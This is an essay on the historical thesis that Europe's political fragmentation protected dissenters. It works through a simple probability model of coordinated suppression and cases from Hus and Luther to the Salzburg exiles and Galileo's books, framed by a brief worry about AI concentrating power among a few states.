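# Did Europe's rival states protect dissent? The fragmentation thesis and a world with few AI powers

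## The claim that a divided Europe protected dissent, and how it is supposed to work

The fragmentation thesis is the claim that Europe's political fragmentation preserved intellectual freedom by making continent-wide suppression fail. Political fragmentation means the division of one cultural region among many independent governments. Europe was an extreme case between about 1450 and 1800, when kingdoms, duchies, republics, bishops' territories and free cities each had their own rules about what people could print and preach. A ruler could burn a book or jail its author in his own territory, but he usually had no power to do the same across the border. According to the thesis, authors in a unified empire could not escape suppression by crossing a border.

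Economic historians use the thesis to help explain why modern science, and later sustained economic growth, began in Europe rather than in China or the Ottoman lands. The thesis is also relevant to a newer worry that advanced AI may concentrate most of the world's power in two or three states, leaving dissenters very few places to go.

### From Hume to Mokyr

The idea dates from the Enlightenment. Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, traces it to the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant, who had rather different things in mind. Hume wrote in a 1742 essay on the rise of the arts and sciences that small neighbouring states favour learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". He was thinking about reputation at least as much as about police, since a great name can suppress thought as effectively as a king can. He expected jealous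 neighbours to refuse to take their opinions from one another, so that a prejudice which swept one country would be checked in the next. Division helps in this passage because it keeps people critical, not because it lets them flee or smuggle anything.

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that Asia's wide plains suited huge empires that only despotism could hold together, while natural barriers divided Europe into medium-sized states that could be governed by law. He was writing about political liberty rather than heresy or books, but proponents of the thesis have compared divided Europe with imperial Asia ever since.

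Kant added a motive for rulers in a 1784 essay on universal history. He argued that rival states watch each other so closely that none can let its own civilisation slacken without losing influence. A ruler who restricts his subjects' liberty damages trade and industry, which weakens him abroad. Self-interest therefore leads rulers to lift the restrictions one after another, eventually even those on religion, whether or not they believe in freedom.

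Edward Gibbon, whose history of the Roman Empire's decline and fall appeared between 1776 and 1789, added the exile to the argument. He observed that a man whom a modern tyrant wished to punish could easily find a secure refuge and a new fortune in another country. A Roman emperor's enemy had no such option, because "the empire of the Romans filled the world". Gibbon also thought that bad rulers were restrained by fear of their neighbours and shame before them, and that rivalry sped up the progress of knowledge. Mokyr finds this picture somewhat exaggerated. Gibbon described Europe's wars as temperate and indecisive, which fits neither the French wars of religion nor the Thirty Years' War.

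Twentieth-century scholars turned these remarks into a theory of economic development. Jean Baechler, a French sociologist, added that division helps only inside a region that shares a culture. If every state were an isolated island, a discovery made on one would be useless on the others, and if the world were a single empire, there would be too little competition. Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), gave the arrangement its lasting name, the "states system", and treated governments somewhat as economists treat firms. Governments competed for taxpayers and for the best citizens, so most of the time they taxed productive people with some restraint, and they courted foreign craftsmen and financed workshops. Peter the Great of Russia and Louis XIV of France are the standard examples of rulers who competed in this way.

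Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, moved the argument from taxes to ideas. He describes thinkers as sellers in a "market for ideas" who try to persuade an audience and are rewarded mostly with reputation. Defenders of an orthodoxy can try to close this market by force. Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, argues that such attempts failed in Europe because suppressing ideas across the continent required authorities in different states to work together, and they repeatedly failed to do so.

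In October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Mokyr half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites of sustained growth through technological progress. The committee's background paper for general readers, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), never mentions political fragmentation, so it does not support reading the prize as an endorsement of the fragmentation thesis. The paper credits Mokyr with showing that growth needs a constant exchange between scientific explanation and practical technique, a supply of skilled artisans and a society open to change. It attributes the weakening of resistance to new technology to the Enlightenment and to institutions such as the British Parliament, where interest groups could strike bargains instead of blocking change.

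Mokyr himself stays closer to the thesis. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) put a competitive and open market for ideas among the four things that matter most for new useful knowledge. His latest book has a different emphasis. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* describes it as contrasting Europeans, who learned to cooperate with non-relatives in guilds, monasteries, cities and universities, with Chinese society, which organised itself around the extended clan. The fragmentation thesis is one strand of the work that won the prize, and it needs its own evidence.

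### Competition between rulers and failure to coordinate

Two claims run together in this literature, and either could be true without the other.

According to the competition claim, which is roughly the position of Kant and Jones, rivalry makes rulers more liberal. A prince needs taxes, skills and prestige, so he allows more freedom at home to avoid driving away the people who provide them. According to Mokyr's coordination-failure claim, rulers may stay as intolerant as ever. Each wants to silence heretics, but they do not silence the same ones at the same time, so a person persecuted by one government can usually find another that has no interest in persecuting them.

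Mokyr doubts the competition claim, at least the version based on taxes, for several reasons. Britain, the most successful economy of the period, was also among the most heavily taxed. European governments spent much of their revenue on wars that fragmentation had helped to cause. They also did not consistently try to keep their most creative subjects. No single country stands out as unusually tolerant. Hugo Grotius fled the Netherlands and Thomas Hobbes fled England, both for Paris, while French dissenters fled to Amsterdam and London. This movement in both directions is easier to explain if every government persecuted somewhat different people than if rivalry was making the leading states liberal.

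The would-be censors quarreled among themselves. In the 1550s the hard-line Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the chief Catholic power, and denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole, who led the Catholic reaction in England, as a heretic. Rebels against Rome could be as willing to suppress ideas as popes were. Philipp Melanchthon, Luther's close ally, responded to Copernicus's theory of a moving earth by saying that "wise rulers should tame the unrestraint of men's minds".

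Mokyr accepts part of the competition claim. Princes competed to offer famous scholars patronage and protection, partly for their advice and partly for the prestige of having them at court. The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other over time. A ruler who learns that he cannot silence a thinker may decide to employ him instead, and Mokyr thinks many governments had reached that point by the later eighteenth century. The philosopher Christian Wolff experienced this change in Prussia. In 1723 the king gave him forty-eight hours to leave the country or hang. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and in 1740 the next king, Frederick the Great, invited him back. Because both mechanisms lead to tolerant courts, a tolerant court in 1770 is weak evidence for either claim over the other.

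Protection from competition and protection from coordination failure would end under different conditions. If competition protects dissenters, the protection ends once rulers no longer need the people they would like to silence. If coordination failure protects them, the protection ends once rulers reach an agreement or come to share an orthodoxy, even if they still need talent.

### Five conditions for a dissenting idea to survive

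Under either claim, borders alone save nobody. Five conditions have to hold.

1. Some ruler must decline to suppress the idea. If every government bans it, the number of governments makes no difference.
2. The author or the text must be able to reach that ruler's territory. A tolerant prince abroad is no help to a prisoner, or to a manuscript in a locked archive.
3. The host must have a reason to admit it. Sheltering a foreign heretic can cost a ruler an ally, so he needs a motive, whether conviction, profit, prestige or spite towards a rival.
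4. The host must be able to resist pressure. Otherwise the refuge lasts only until a stronger power demands that he close it.
5. The work must travel back to readers elsewhere. Without that, exile saves the author while the ban still succeeds in the place where it applied.

The lives that Mokyr collects show how these can fail separately. Bernardino Ochino, a Franciscan preacher from Siena, repeatedly found rulers who would admit him but kept losing their protection. He fled a summons from the Roman Inquisition and went to Geneva, then to England until the Catholic Mary Tudor came to the throne, then to Zurich, which expelled him, and then to Poland. In 1564 Poland gave in to pressure from the papacy and banished him too, and he died in Moravia.

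The Spanish authorities in Naples held the Italian friar and philosopher Tommaso Campanella for twenty-seven years, beyond the reach of rival states, so Europe's divisions could not free him. Sympathetic Catholic rulers, including the Emperor Rudolf, used their influence on his behalf, and conditions were mild enough for him to write seven books in prison. After his release he got into trouble again, and the French ambassador helped him leave Italy. France was anxious to embarrass Spain, which makes his escape a very clear case of the third condition.

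The case of Pierre Bayle, a French sceptic who had settled in Rotterdam, shows what the fifth condition adds. When the public hangman in Paris burned his critique of a Catholic history of Calvinism, the publicity greatly increased its potential readership. Bayle was out of reach, but his brother Jacob was still in France and died in jail there, reputedly because the authorities could not seize Pierre.

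### A simple model

The first condition can be illustrated with arithmetic. Suppose there are n rulers, and each suppresses a given idea with probability p, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them suppress it is pⁿ. If there are thirty harsh rulers, with p = 0.9, that chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. So although none of these rulers is liberal and each would ban the idea nine times out of ten, at least one leaves it alone about 96 per cent of the time. This is the most favourable case for the coordination-failure claim.

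The result depends heavily on independence. So suppose instead that with probability c all the rulers act as one, because they have signed a treaty, obey the same church or share the same fear. They then make a single joint decision, which goes against the idea with probability p. With probability 1 − c they decide separately, as before. The chance of suppression everywhere becomes

cp + (1 − c)pⁿ.

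With c = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the first term is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the second is 0.7 × 0.042, or about 0.03. The total is about 30 per cent, seven times the earlier figure, even though no state has become less tolerant or disappeared. The table gives the same calculation for other values, always with p = 0.9.

| Number of rulers | Never act as one (c = 0) | Act as one 10% of the time | Act as one 30% of the time |
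|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 51% |
| 30 | 4% | 13% | 30% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 9% | 27% |

The last column shows that adding rulers eventually does little to reduce the risk. The term pⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, but cp does not depend on n, so adding states cannot bring the risk below cp. At thirty rulers and c = 0.3, one more ruler reduces the risk by about 0.3 of a percentage point, while lowering c by one percentage point reduces it by almost three times as much. Thirty rulers who act together three times in ten protect an idea only slightly better than eleven fully independent rulers would. With only two or three powers, the number of powers matters more because pⁿ is still large.

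The figures are illustrative, not taken from historical records, and only the shape of the result should carry over to history. The model is still useful for describing Mokyr's evidence. His example of successful coordination is the execution of Jan Hus, a Bohemian reformer burned at the stake in 1415, before the Reformation. The Catholic Church was the only body that might have organised such efforts across the continent, and after the Reformation it had lost control of the countries that turned Protestant and some of its power in Catholic ones, especially France. In the model's terms, the Reformation lowered c and may have barely changed p.

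In practice, correlation is also stronger within groups of rulers than between them, which a single number does not capture. If thirty rulers each followed one of two churches exactly, they would behave like two rulers, and the chance of suppression everywhere would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

The model makes two further simplifications, which have opposite effects on its estimate. It covers only the first of the five conditions, so the 96 per cent above is an upper limit on the chance of survival: the author may still fail to escape, or the host may give in to pressure. It also has each ruler decide only once, whereas real rulers died and their successors decided afresh. Mokyr relies on this when he argues that states were not all intolerant at the same time or on the same issues. A new reign could help or harm an individual exile: one allowed Wolff to return home, while another forced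 Ochino to leave England.

### What would count as evidence

Stories of escape are plentiful, but they are poor evidence on their own. Historians remember Bayle and Campanella because their work survived. A preacher burned with his only manuscript leaves little for a biographer, and a writer who watched the burning and decided to keep quiet leaves nothing. Judging the risk only from those who survived it is survivorship bias. Mokyr writes that heretics rarely failed to find refuge, and he calls four executed men exceptions: Miguel Servetus in Geneva, Giordano Bruno in Rome, Lucilio Vanini in Toulouse and Ferrante Pallavicino in Avignon. He adds that they had been careless, which may be true. But to call them exceptions, one needs to know how many people ran the risk, and that number can't be worked out from his list of ten "successful rebels". A count should also specify whether it measures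 the survival of people or of their ideas, since one of the ten, the French logician Petrus Ramus, died in the St Bartholomew's massacre of 1572, though his ideas survived.

Mokyr gathered biographical data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. On average they moved between towns or countries 3.7 times. Those born between 1500 and 1550 moved most, 4.8 times, and those born between 1650 and 1700 only 3.3 times. He reads a decline of this kind as consistent with the thesis, because people had less need to flee as persecution weakened. He also acknowledges an identification problem, which is that some major innovators never had to flee because their rulers already knew that they could. It is hard to see what pattern of mobility would have counted against the thesis, since frequent moves would show people leaving and rare moves could show that the threat of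 leaving was enough.

The regional figures are also mixed. Scientists born in Germany moved 5.1 times on average, which fits the argument, but those born in Italy, which was also divided into many states, moved 3.3 times, less than the overall average. Many moves were for study or a salary, and the count includes moves within a single state. Region, period of birth and length of life together account for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The sample also comes mostly from modern reference works on science and philosophy, so it misses people who were silenced. A better study would start with everyone a court accused, or every title a censor banned, and trace what happened to them.

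Fragmentation is hard to measure, as the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse explained in a seminar reported in *What Counts as a State?* (2026), from Stanford's Europe Center. Leaving out city-states makes Europe's states appear to become fewer and larger over time, while including them makes the continent look more fragmented. Including Russia or the Ottoman Empire makes the average state seem to grow. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, could be counted as one state or many, because it was one of Europe's largest political units but had overlapping authorities and no clear centre. Results also depend on whether researchers count borders or measure concentration, and even on the size of the grid squares they lay over the map.

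She also warns of a circular argument. If a scholar leaves out Russia and the Ottomans because their institutions were not "European", the finding that Europe had distinctive institutions follows from the definition. Supporters of the fragmentation thesis have an obvious temptation to leave both out, since both were large empires.

All this means that n has no single correct value in the model. Mokyr adds a further complication, which is that power was also divided inside states. Universities, boroughs and guilds had their own jurisdictions, the Dutch central government was weak, and much of England's administration was done by local magistrates, who often had their own views. A dissenter could sometimes find shelter without crossing a border. If that was common, a count of sovereign states understates the protection that division gave, and it credits rivalry between states with some protection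 that came from weak government at home.

Europe's division is also hard to separate from other changes that happened at the same time. DeLong, in *On the Birth of Science as We Know It*, lists divided and status-hungry elites as only one of several forces behind early modern science, along with instrument-making, a religious climate that often permitted empirical inquiry, printing, and institutions that made reliable knowledge easier to establish. Trade was growing too. Because these forces reinforced each other, it is hard to tell from European history alone how much each contributed. Mokyr argues that printing was not a sufficient cause because strong authorities could control or ban the presses, and he points out that nobody in the Ottoman Empire printed a book in Arabic script before 1729. This is a fair argument that politics decided what printing could do, but it does not show what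 Europe's division would have achieved without the press.

The best-known objection to the thesis is that other regions were divided too. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Mokyr grants that India and the Middle East were also divided among many rulers for long periods, and Africa even more so, yet none of these regions had a take-off like Europe's. He answers that Europe combined many governments with a single scholarly readership, which gave authors a market far larger than any censor's territory.

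However, the objection and the answer both concern economic growth, which is a more distant outcome than the survival of a banned idea. A divided region might have sheltered heretics for centuries and stayed poor. Testing the claim about dissent requires looking at what happened to dissenters, and the most informative places are those that had either division or the press, but not both.

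## Luther's survival and the rule that each prince chose his subjects' faith

Jan Hus and Martin Luther come close to such a test, because both lived in a divided Europe but only Luther had the printing press. Doucette (2024), in *Why Was Central Europe Characterized by Political Fragmentation?*, dates the Holy Roman Empire's unusual fragmentation to the years after Emperor Frederick II died in 1250. The Empire had therefore been fragmented for more than a century when Hus began preaching in Prague around 1400.

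Hus attacked the wealth of the clergy and the sale of indulgences, which promised buyers relief from punishment for their sins. When Rome excommunicated him, Bohemian nobles sheltered him in their castles for about two years. He left their protection in 1414 to defend himself before the Council of Constance, because Sigismund, the German king, had promised him safe conduct. The council jailed him within a month. Sigismund objected but gave way when the churchmen threatened to go home, because he needed the council to end a schism in which three men claimed to be pope. Hus refused to recant, and on 6 July 1415 the authorities burned him.

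In the earlier model's terms, c was unusually high in 1415. Rulers who agreed on little else had sent delegates to Constance to restore a single church, and none had a reason to disrupt the council to protect a Bohemian preacher.

Hus's followers took up arms, defeated a series of crusades, and in 1436 won an agreement that let lay people in Bohemia take wine as well as bread at communion, one of their main demands. Mokyr is right that Hus "had still been suppressed", but his movement was only partly suppressed. Still, it won few converts outside Bohemia and Moravia. It lacked the fifth condition, a way for the work to reach readers elsewhere.

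### Why the ban on Luther failed in Saxony

Luther was a friar and professor at Wittenberg, in Saxony, when he published his theses against indulgences in 1517. The pope excommunicated him in January 1521. That April he defended himself at Worms before the emperor Charles V and the imperial diet, the assembly of the Empire's princes and cities. Like Hus, he had a safe conduct, and Charles honoured it. In May Charles issued the Edict of Worms, which outlawed Luther, forbade anyone to shelter him and banned his books. By then Frederick the Wise, who ruled Luther's part of Saxony, had arranged for horsemen to stage a kidnapping on the road home and hide him in the Wartburg castle. There Luther translated the New Testament into German.

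Frederick was not a Lutheran in 1521. He owned one of the largest collections of relics in Germany and stayed in the old Church almost until his death in 1525. But he had founded the university at Wittenberg, where Luther was the most famous teacher. Part of the money from the indulgence that Luther attacked went to the Archbishop of Mainz, whose family competed with Frederick's. Frederick also objected to a court in Rome trying one of his subjects, and from 1518 he insisted on a hearing in Germany. None of these motives required a belief in toleration.

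Frederick was also able to refuse because he was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. When the old emperor died in January 1519, Pope Leo X hoped to keep Charles off the throne and courted Frederick as an ally, so Rome let the case against Luther rest for months. Charles won the election anyway, but only after promising not to outlaw any German without a hearing. That promise led to Luther's hearing at the Diet of Worms. Frederick left the diet before Charles signed the edict, and nobody formally served it on him.

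Charles had other wars to fight. He also ruled Spain, the Low Countries and much of Italy. He left the German lands in 1522 and stayed away until 1530, fighting France for much of that time. The Ottomans destroyed the Hungarian army in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529, and Charles needed the princes' troops and money to fight them. At Nuremberg in 1532 he suspended the Edict of Worms and stopped the trials of Protestants before the imperial court. Cantoni (2010), in *Adopting a New Religion*, lists these wars among the coincidences that let Luther's protest spread when Hus's had not, along with the printing press and the power struggles between pope, emperor and princes.

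Even with more time, Charles would have had trouble suppressing Luther, because he had no officials of his own in most territories and his edicts took effect only where the local prince chose to enforce them. Frederick's cousin Duke George, who ruled the other part of Saxony, banned Luther's New Testament in Leipzig, while printers in Wittenberg, about seventy kilometres away, went on producing it. In the Low Countries, Charles was himself the territorial ruler. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that the Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants there between 1523 and 1555. Charles held the same convictions in both places, but he killed Luther's followers where he governed directly and could not reach Luther in Saxony. This contrast is better evidence that jurisdiction mattered than Luther's escape alone.

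The events of the 1540s show how much the Protestants' safety depended on the emperor being busy elsewhere. By 1546 Charles had made peace with France and a truce with the Ottomans. He attacked the Schmalkaldic League, the alliance of Protestant princes and cities, and within a year he had beaten it and taken Wittenberg, where Luther had been buried the year before. A change of alliances undid the victory. In 1552 Maurice of Saxony, who had fought for Charles, turned on him with the help of Henry II of France. Henry was a Catholic who was burning Protestants at home, so his support for Maurice was a clear failure of coordination between Catholic rulers.

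### Measuring how the Reformation spread

The story of Luther and Frederick is a single case, but several researchers have tried to find out what mattered across hundreds of towns and territories.

Rubin collected data on whether cities in western and central Europe had a press by 1500 and whether they were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. When he controls for city size, bishops' seats and geography, he finds that cities with presses were more likely to turn Protestant. Without these controls the association is negative, because presses clustered in large cities and bishops' seats, where the Reformation had less success for other reasons. To try to separate cause from correlation, he uses a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether the city had a press but should not otherwise affect its religion. Gutenberg invented the European press in Mainz,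 and printers spread outwards from there.

| Year | Effect of a press, with controls only | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no significant effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The abstract of the published version, Rubin (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. Rubin attributes the gap between the two columns to the Church's heavy use of early presses, which would hide the effect of printing in a simple comparison.

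The larger figures may be unreliable. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, simulated ideas spreading from several centres, or from none, and found that distance from an arbitrary point still often looked statistically significant. It is also doubtful that Luther's ideas spread gradually outward from one centre. Between 1517 and 1530 printers in 63 cities published works by or about Luther, and a city's distance from Wittenberg did not predict when they started. Pamphlet titles published both within and beyond 400 kilometres of Wittenberg appeared in the outer zone only about a month later on average. It is safer to read Rubin's results as showing an association of roughly ten points, which does not rely on the Mainz instrument but is weaker evidence of cause.

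If news travelled that fast, something other than access to Luther's writings must explain why some rulers converted and others did not. Cantoni studied 103 territories of the Empire, 37 of them self-governing imperial cities. Territories were less likely to be Protestant by 1600 if they were ruled by churchmen, larger, or farther from Wittenberg. The 2011 version of *Adopting a New Religion* estimates that an extra 150 kilometres lowered the probability by about 20 percentage points. Cantoni attributes the effect of distance to military risk. Saxony was powerful and converted early, so a small prince nearby could hope for help if the emperor's troops came.

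He tests this by dividing the century into five periods and asking whether rulers followed their neighbours, giving nearer neighbours more weight. When the weighted share of Protestant neighbours rose by 0.2, a territory became about 17 percentage points more likely to convert in the next period. Large territories, which could defend themselves, responded less. The effect was strongest between 1533 and 1538, when the legal position was still uncertain, and later faded. Neighbours' later conversions did not predict a ruler's choice, which makes a hidden common cause less likely. However, the estimate rests on only 74 territories and becomes less precise once he allows for the general trend towards Protestantism.

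Cantoni's result complicates the simple model, in which each ruler decides alone and any connection between rulers makes suppression easier. In the Empire, princes who sheltered the Reformation made it safer for others to do the same. A host's ability to resist pressure, the fourth condition, therefore depended partly on other hosts.

Other studies examine cities and local elites rather than princes. According to a column on Naked Capitalism, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), cities where more printing firms had competed before the Reformation later produced more Protestant material, even after allowing for how much they had printed earlier. Another study, *Spreading Like Wildfire* (2020), traces Luther's personal ties to local elites and treats those ties as a channel of conversion. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, caution that the German experience with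 printing may not hold for other countries.

The most direct test of the role of fragmentation itself is Grzymala-Busse's *How the Popes Helped Luther* (2024), which finds a strong association between territorial fragmentation and the rise and spread of the Reformation. She argues that autonomous local rulers could protect reformers from central authorities and local rivals, while a king with centralized power could more easily adopt the new religion or defeat it.

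None of this work cleanly separates the effect of fragmentation from that of printing. Most of the variation in Rubin's data comes from cities inside the Empire, so we can't use it to tell what presses would have done in a unified state. Grzymala-Busse measures fragmentation, but small states and early presses were concentrated in the same German-speaking lands. Doucette dates the fragmentation to two centuries before Gutenberg, so printing cannot have caused it. But fragmentation may have helped printing spread in Germany, because no single authority could license or close every press. If so, part of the effect Rubin attributes to the press is due to fragmentation.

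Rubin's main estimates exclude countries where every city ended up with the same religion. Among these, Italy had many states and many presses but stayed Catholic. England and the Scandinavian kingdoms were far less divided, and they turned Protestant because their kings decided it. Fragmentation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of religion. In Germany, it seems to have given the Protestant movement a chance to outlast a hostile overlord.

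### The Peace of Augsburg

All of these studies measure whether a city or its ruler became Protestant, which is a poor guide to how free the inhabitants were. In September 1555 the diet at Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and his subjects had to follow. Lawyers later summed up the rule as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose realm, his religion".

Subjects who could not accept the prince's choice had the right to sell their property, pay the customary dues and leave with their families. This was a real improvement on the older heresy laws, under which they might have faced execution. But the peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans, and excluded Calvinists and Anabaptists. Governments of both confessions persecuted the Anabaptists. The peace also limited rulers' freedom to choose. A prince-bishop who turned Lutheran had to give up his office and lands,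 and imperial cities where both faiths already worshipped were supposed to keep both.

According to Cantoni, few cities in the Empire still differed in religion from their ruler by 1600. The main exceptions were in Jülich-Kleve-Berg on the lower Rhine, in Upper Austria and in Silesia, where Protestant towns had Catholic lords. Elsewhere the ruler and the larger towns shared a religion, either because they agreed or because the ruler could now legally enforce his choice.

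Letting each prince choose his subjects' faith can keep a continent diverse while leaving very little freedom in any one place. Suppose one territory has 80 Catholics and 20 Lutherans, and another has 80 Lutherans and 20 Catholics. If two people from the same territory meet at random, the chance that they differ in religion is about 32 per cent. If each ruler then expels his minority and the other takes them in, that chance falls to zero, even though the region still has a hundred Catholics and a hundred Lutherans. The fragmentation thesis is mainly a claim about diversity across the region, but a person who wanted to dissent and stay at home would have cared about diversity within the territory.

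### The cost in war, and what Westphalia changed

The settlement lasted, with growing strain, until 1618, when Bohemian Protestants rose against their Habsburg king and the Thirty Years War began. Denmark, Sweden and France joined in turn. Most historians' estimates of the dead fall between 4.5 and 8 million. Peter Wilson, whose *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) is a standard modern history of the war, puts the Empire's losses at about five million people, or a fifth of its prewar population. Germany lost a smaller share in either world war. Disease and hunger killed far more people than battle did. A common estimate for the French wars of religion (1562–1598) is two to four million deaths.

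Religion does not explain all of this. Catholic France paid for Sweden's Protestant army and later fought beside it to weaken the Habsburgs. The same rivalry between France and the Habsburgs had rescued the Lutheran princes in 1552. The quarrels that stopped Catholic rulers from suppressing heresy together were often wars, and one of those wars emptied whole districts of Germany in the 1630s.

Mokyr concedes much of this. He calls the states system a double-edged sword whose violence was at times so destructive that it wiped out "whatever benefits may have accrued", and he says attempts to suppress heresy became extremely destructive when dynastic interests were involved. But he argues that suppression still failed in the long run outside a few areas such as Spain. That may well be right, and it supports the claim that ideas survived. It doesn't settle whether their survival justified the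 violence, or whether a less divided Europe could have preserved them without it.

The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 admitted Calvinism as a third lawful confession and fixed the public religion of each territory as it had stood on 1 January 1624. As Cantoni explains, a prince could still convert, but he could no longer make his subjects convert with him. Minorities that had worshipped lawfully in 1624 kept their rights. Other minorities could in principle pray at home, but a ruler could tell them to leave, with at least three years to settle their affairs. The Habsburgs refused to accept these limits in most of their lands, and Anabaptists still had no legal place anywhere in the Empire.

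### Salzburg, 1731–32

The prince-archbishopric of Salzburg shows how the right to leave worked in practice. Lutheranism survived quietly among the farmers and miners of its mountain valleys. In the 1680s the archbishop expelled some of them and kept many of their children behind to raise as Catholics. One of the exiles, a miner named Joseph Schaitberger, settled in Nuremberg and wrote letters of encouragement to those who had stayed. Smugglers carried the printed letters into the valleys, where families read them in secret for decades.

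Archbishop Leopold Anton von Firmian decided to end this. When his officials toured the valleys in the summer of 1731, around 20,000 people declared themselves Lutheran, apparently expecting the imperial treaties to protect them. On 31 October Firmian signed an edict ordering them out. He called them rebels, which in his view gave them no claim to the three years. Servants and labourers without land had eight days to leave, and property owners had one to three months. The first groups left as winter began. After protests from Protestant governments, he gave the landowners until the following April, but with so many families selling at once, they could not expect a fair price for their farms.

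In February 1732 King Frederick William I of Prussia invited the exiles to settle in his lands. He was a devout Protestant, and he needed settlers because plague had killed perhaps a third of the people of East Prussia about twenty years earlier and left farms empty. Most of the exiles settled there, hundreds of miles from home, and a few went to the new British colony of Georgia. Frederick William was willing to take them and too strong for an archbishop to threaten. This is about as well as the fragmentation thesis can work for ordinary people, and it depended on a king who shared the exiles' religion and was short of labour.

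Firmian's edict had turned the right to leave into an order to do so on a date he chose. Lutherans who wanted to stay in Salzburg had to conform or hide, as their grandparents had, but now among far fewer neighbours.

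## Galileo's condemnation and the move of Copernican science northward

A century before the archbishop of Salzburg forced his Lutherans to leave, the Roman Inquisition kept Galileo Galilei in Italy for the rest of his life, but it failed to keep his books there. Supporters of the fragmentation thesis cite the books' escape as proof that borders defeated censorship. Some historians also argue that his condemnation drove the new astronomy and physics out of Italy to the Protestant north. The escape of the books is well documented, but the larger claim is much harder to establish.

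### What Rome banned in 1616 and 1633

In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus published *De revolutionibus* in Nuremberg, arguing that the earth moves around the sun. Rome took no official action against the book for 73 years. In *The Silence of the Wolves*, Wolters argues that Rome waited partly because cosmology mattered little to a church fighting for survival against the Protestants. He also thinks the eventual ban depended heavily on Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who combined an old doctrine that theology outranks all other knowledge with a newer one that only the Church may interpret the Bible.

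Two committees of cardinals were involved, the Congregation of the Holy Office, or Roman Inquisition, which judged people, and the Congregation of the Index, which judged books. In February 1616 the Inquisition's theologians called the idea of a motionless sun heretical, and Bellarmine privately warned Galileo to abandon it. On 5 March the Congregation of the Index published a milder verdict, that the earth's motion was "false and altogether opposed to Holy Scripture". It suspended Copernicus's book pending correction and banned a pamphlet by the friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini that reconciled Copernicus with the Bible.

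Kelly (2026), in *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism*, argues that before 1616 Galileo had never asserted that Copernicus's theory was true, and that the pope and cardinals wrongly assumed he had. This can only hold for his public statements, because in a 1597 letter he told the astronomer Johannes Kepler that he privately supported Copernicus.

In 1632 Galileo published his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* in Florence, with a licence from the censors. The book was nominally even-handed, but almost all readers could see that it favoured Copernicus. The Inquisition summoned Galileo to Rome and in June 1633 found him "vehemently suspected of heresy". It banned the book, made him kneel and renounce the belief that the earth moves, and sentenced him to prison. Pope Urban VIII commuted the sentence to house arrest. Galileo died in his villa at Arcetri, outside Florence,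 in January 1642.

Until 1610 Galileo taught at Padua, in the Venetian Republic, which was better able than Tuscany to resist Rome. Venice had expelled the Jesuits in 1606 and defied a papal interdict. He left for Florence because the Medici offered him a court title and a salary without teaching duties. A Venetian friend, Giovanfrancesco Sagredo, warned him that he would not find the same liberty there. In 1632 the Grand Duke of Tuscany protested through his ambassador and then let Galileo go to Rome. Competition between patrons, which is supposed to protect thinkers, had led Galileo to a weaker protector, though Venice might have given him up too, as it had Giordano Bruno in 1593.

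### How the books left Italy

Copies of the *Dialogue* had gone abroad before the ban. Elia Diodati, a Protestant lawyer in Paris and an old friend of Galileo, arranged for a Latin translation that scholars outside Italy could read. Matthias Bernegger, a professor in the Lutheran imperial city of Strasbourg, translated the book, and the Elzeviers, a Dutch family of printers and booksellers, financed the 1635 edition.

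Galileo's last book, the *Two New Sciences*, was harder to publish. It dealt with the strength of materials and the motion of falling bodies and did not argue for Copernicus. But when Fulgenzio Micanzio, a friar who advised the Venetian government, tried to have it printed in Venice, he learned that the inquisitor there had orders to stop any work by Galileo, old or new. Louis Elzevier visited Galileo in 1636 and agreed to publish the book. Micanzio helped forward the manuscript, and the Elzevier press in Leiden published the book in 1638. In the dedication, Galileo claimed to be surprised that a manuscript he had given to a French nobleman had reached a printer. About fifty copies arrived in Rome early the next year and sold quickly, and the Inquisition took no action.

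Mokyr, in his VoxEU column, cites these two editions as examples of how intellectuals could exploit a divided Europe. The texts met the five conditions. Strasbourg and Leiden had no reason to obey Rome, the Elzeviers expected to make money, and the books travelled back to Italian readers. But Galileo himself did not meet the second condition, because he was nearly seventy at his trial, blind by the time the Leiden edition appeared, and legally barred from leaving Arcetri.

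### Campanella and the French ambassador

The nobleman in Galileo's dedication was François de Noailles, France's ambassador in Rome, who had studied under Galileo at Padua. Noailles appealed to the pope but failed to win a pardon for Galileo. He had more success helping Tommaso Campanella, a friar who had spent twenty-seven years in the prisons of Spanish Naples.

Spain imprisoned Campanella for planning a revolt in 1599 against its rule in Calabria, so his offence was political as well as religious. While he was in prison, Tobias Adami, a visiting German Lutheran, took several of his manuscripts to Frankfurt and had them printed there, including a defence of Galileo in 1622. After the Spanish released Campanella in 1626, the Inquisition took charge of him in Rome, where Urban VIII found his knowledge of astrology useful. In 1634 the Spanish uncovered another plot in Naples, involving one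 of Campanella's followers, and wanted Campanella back. Noailles got him out of Rome in disguise, apparently with the pope's knowledge. Louis XIII gave him a pension, and he spent his last years in Paris publishing his works.

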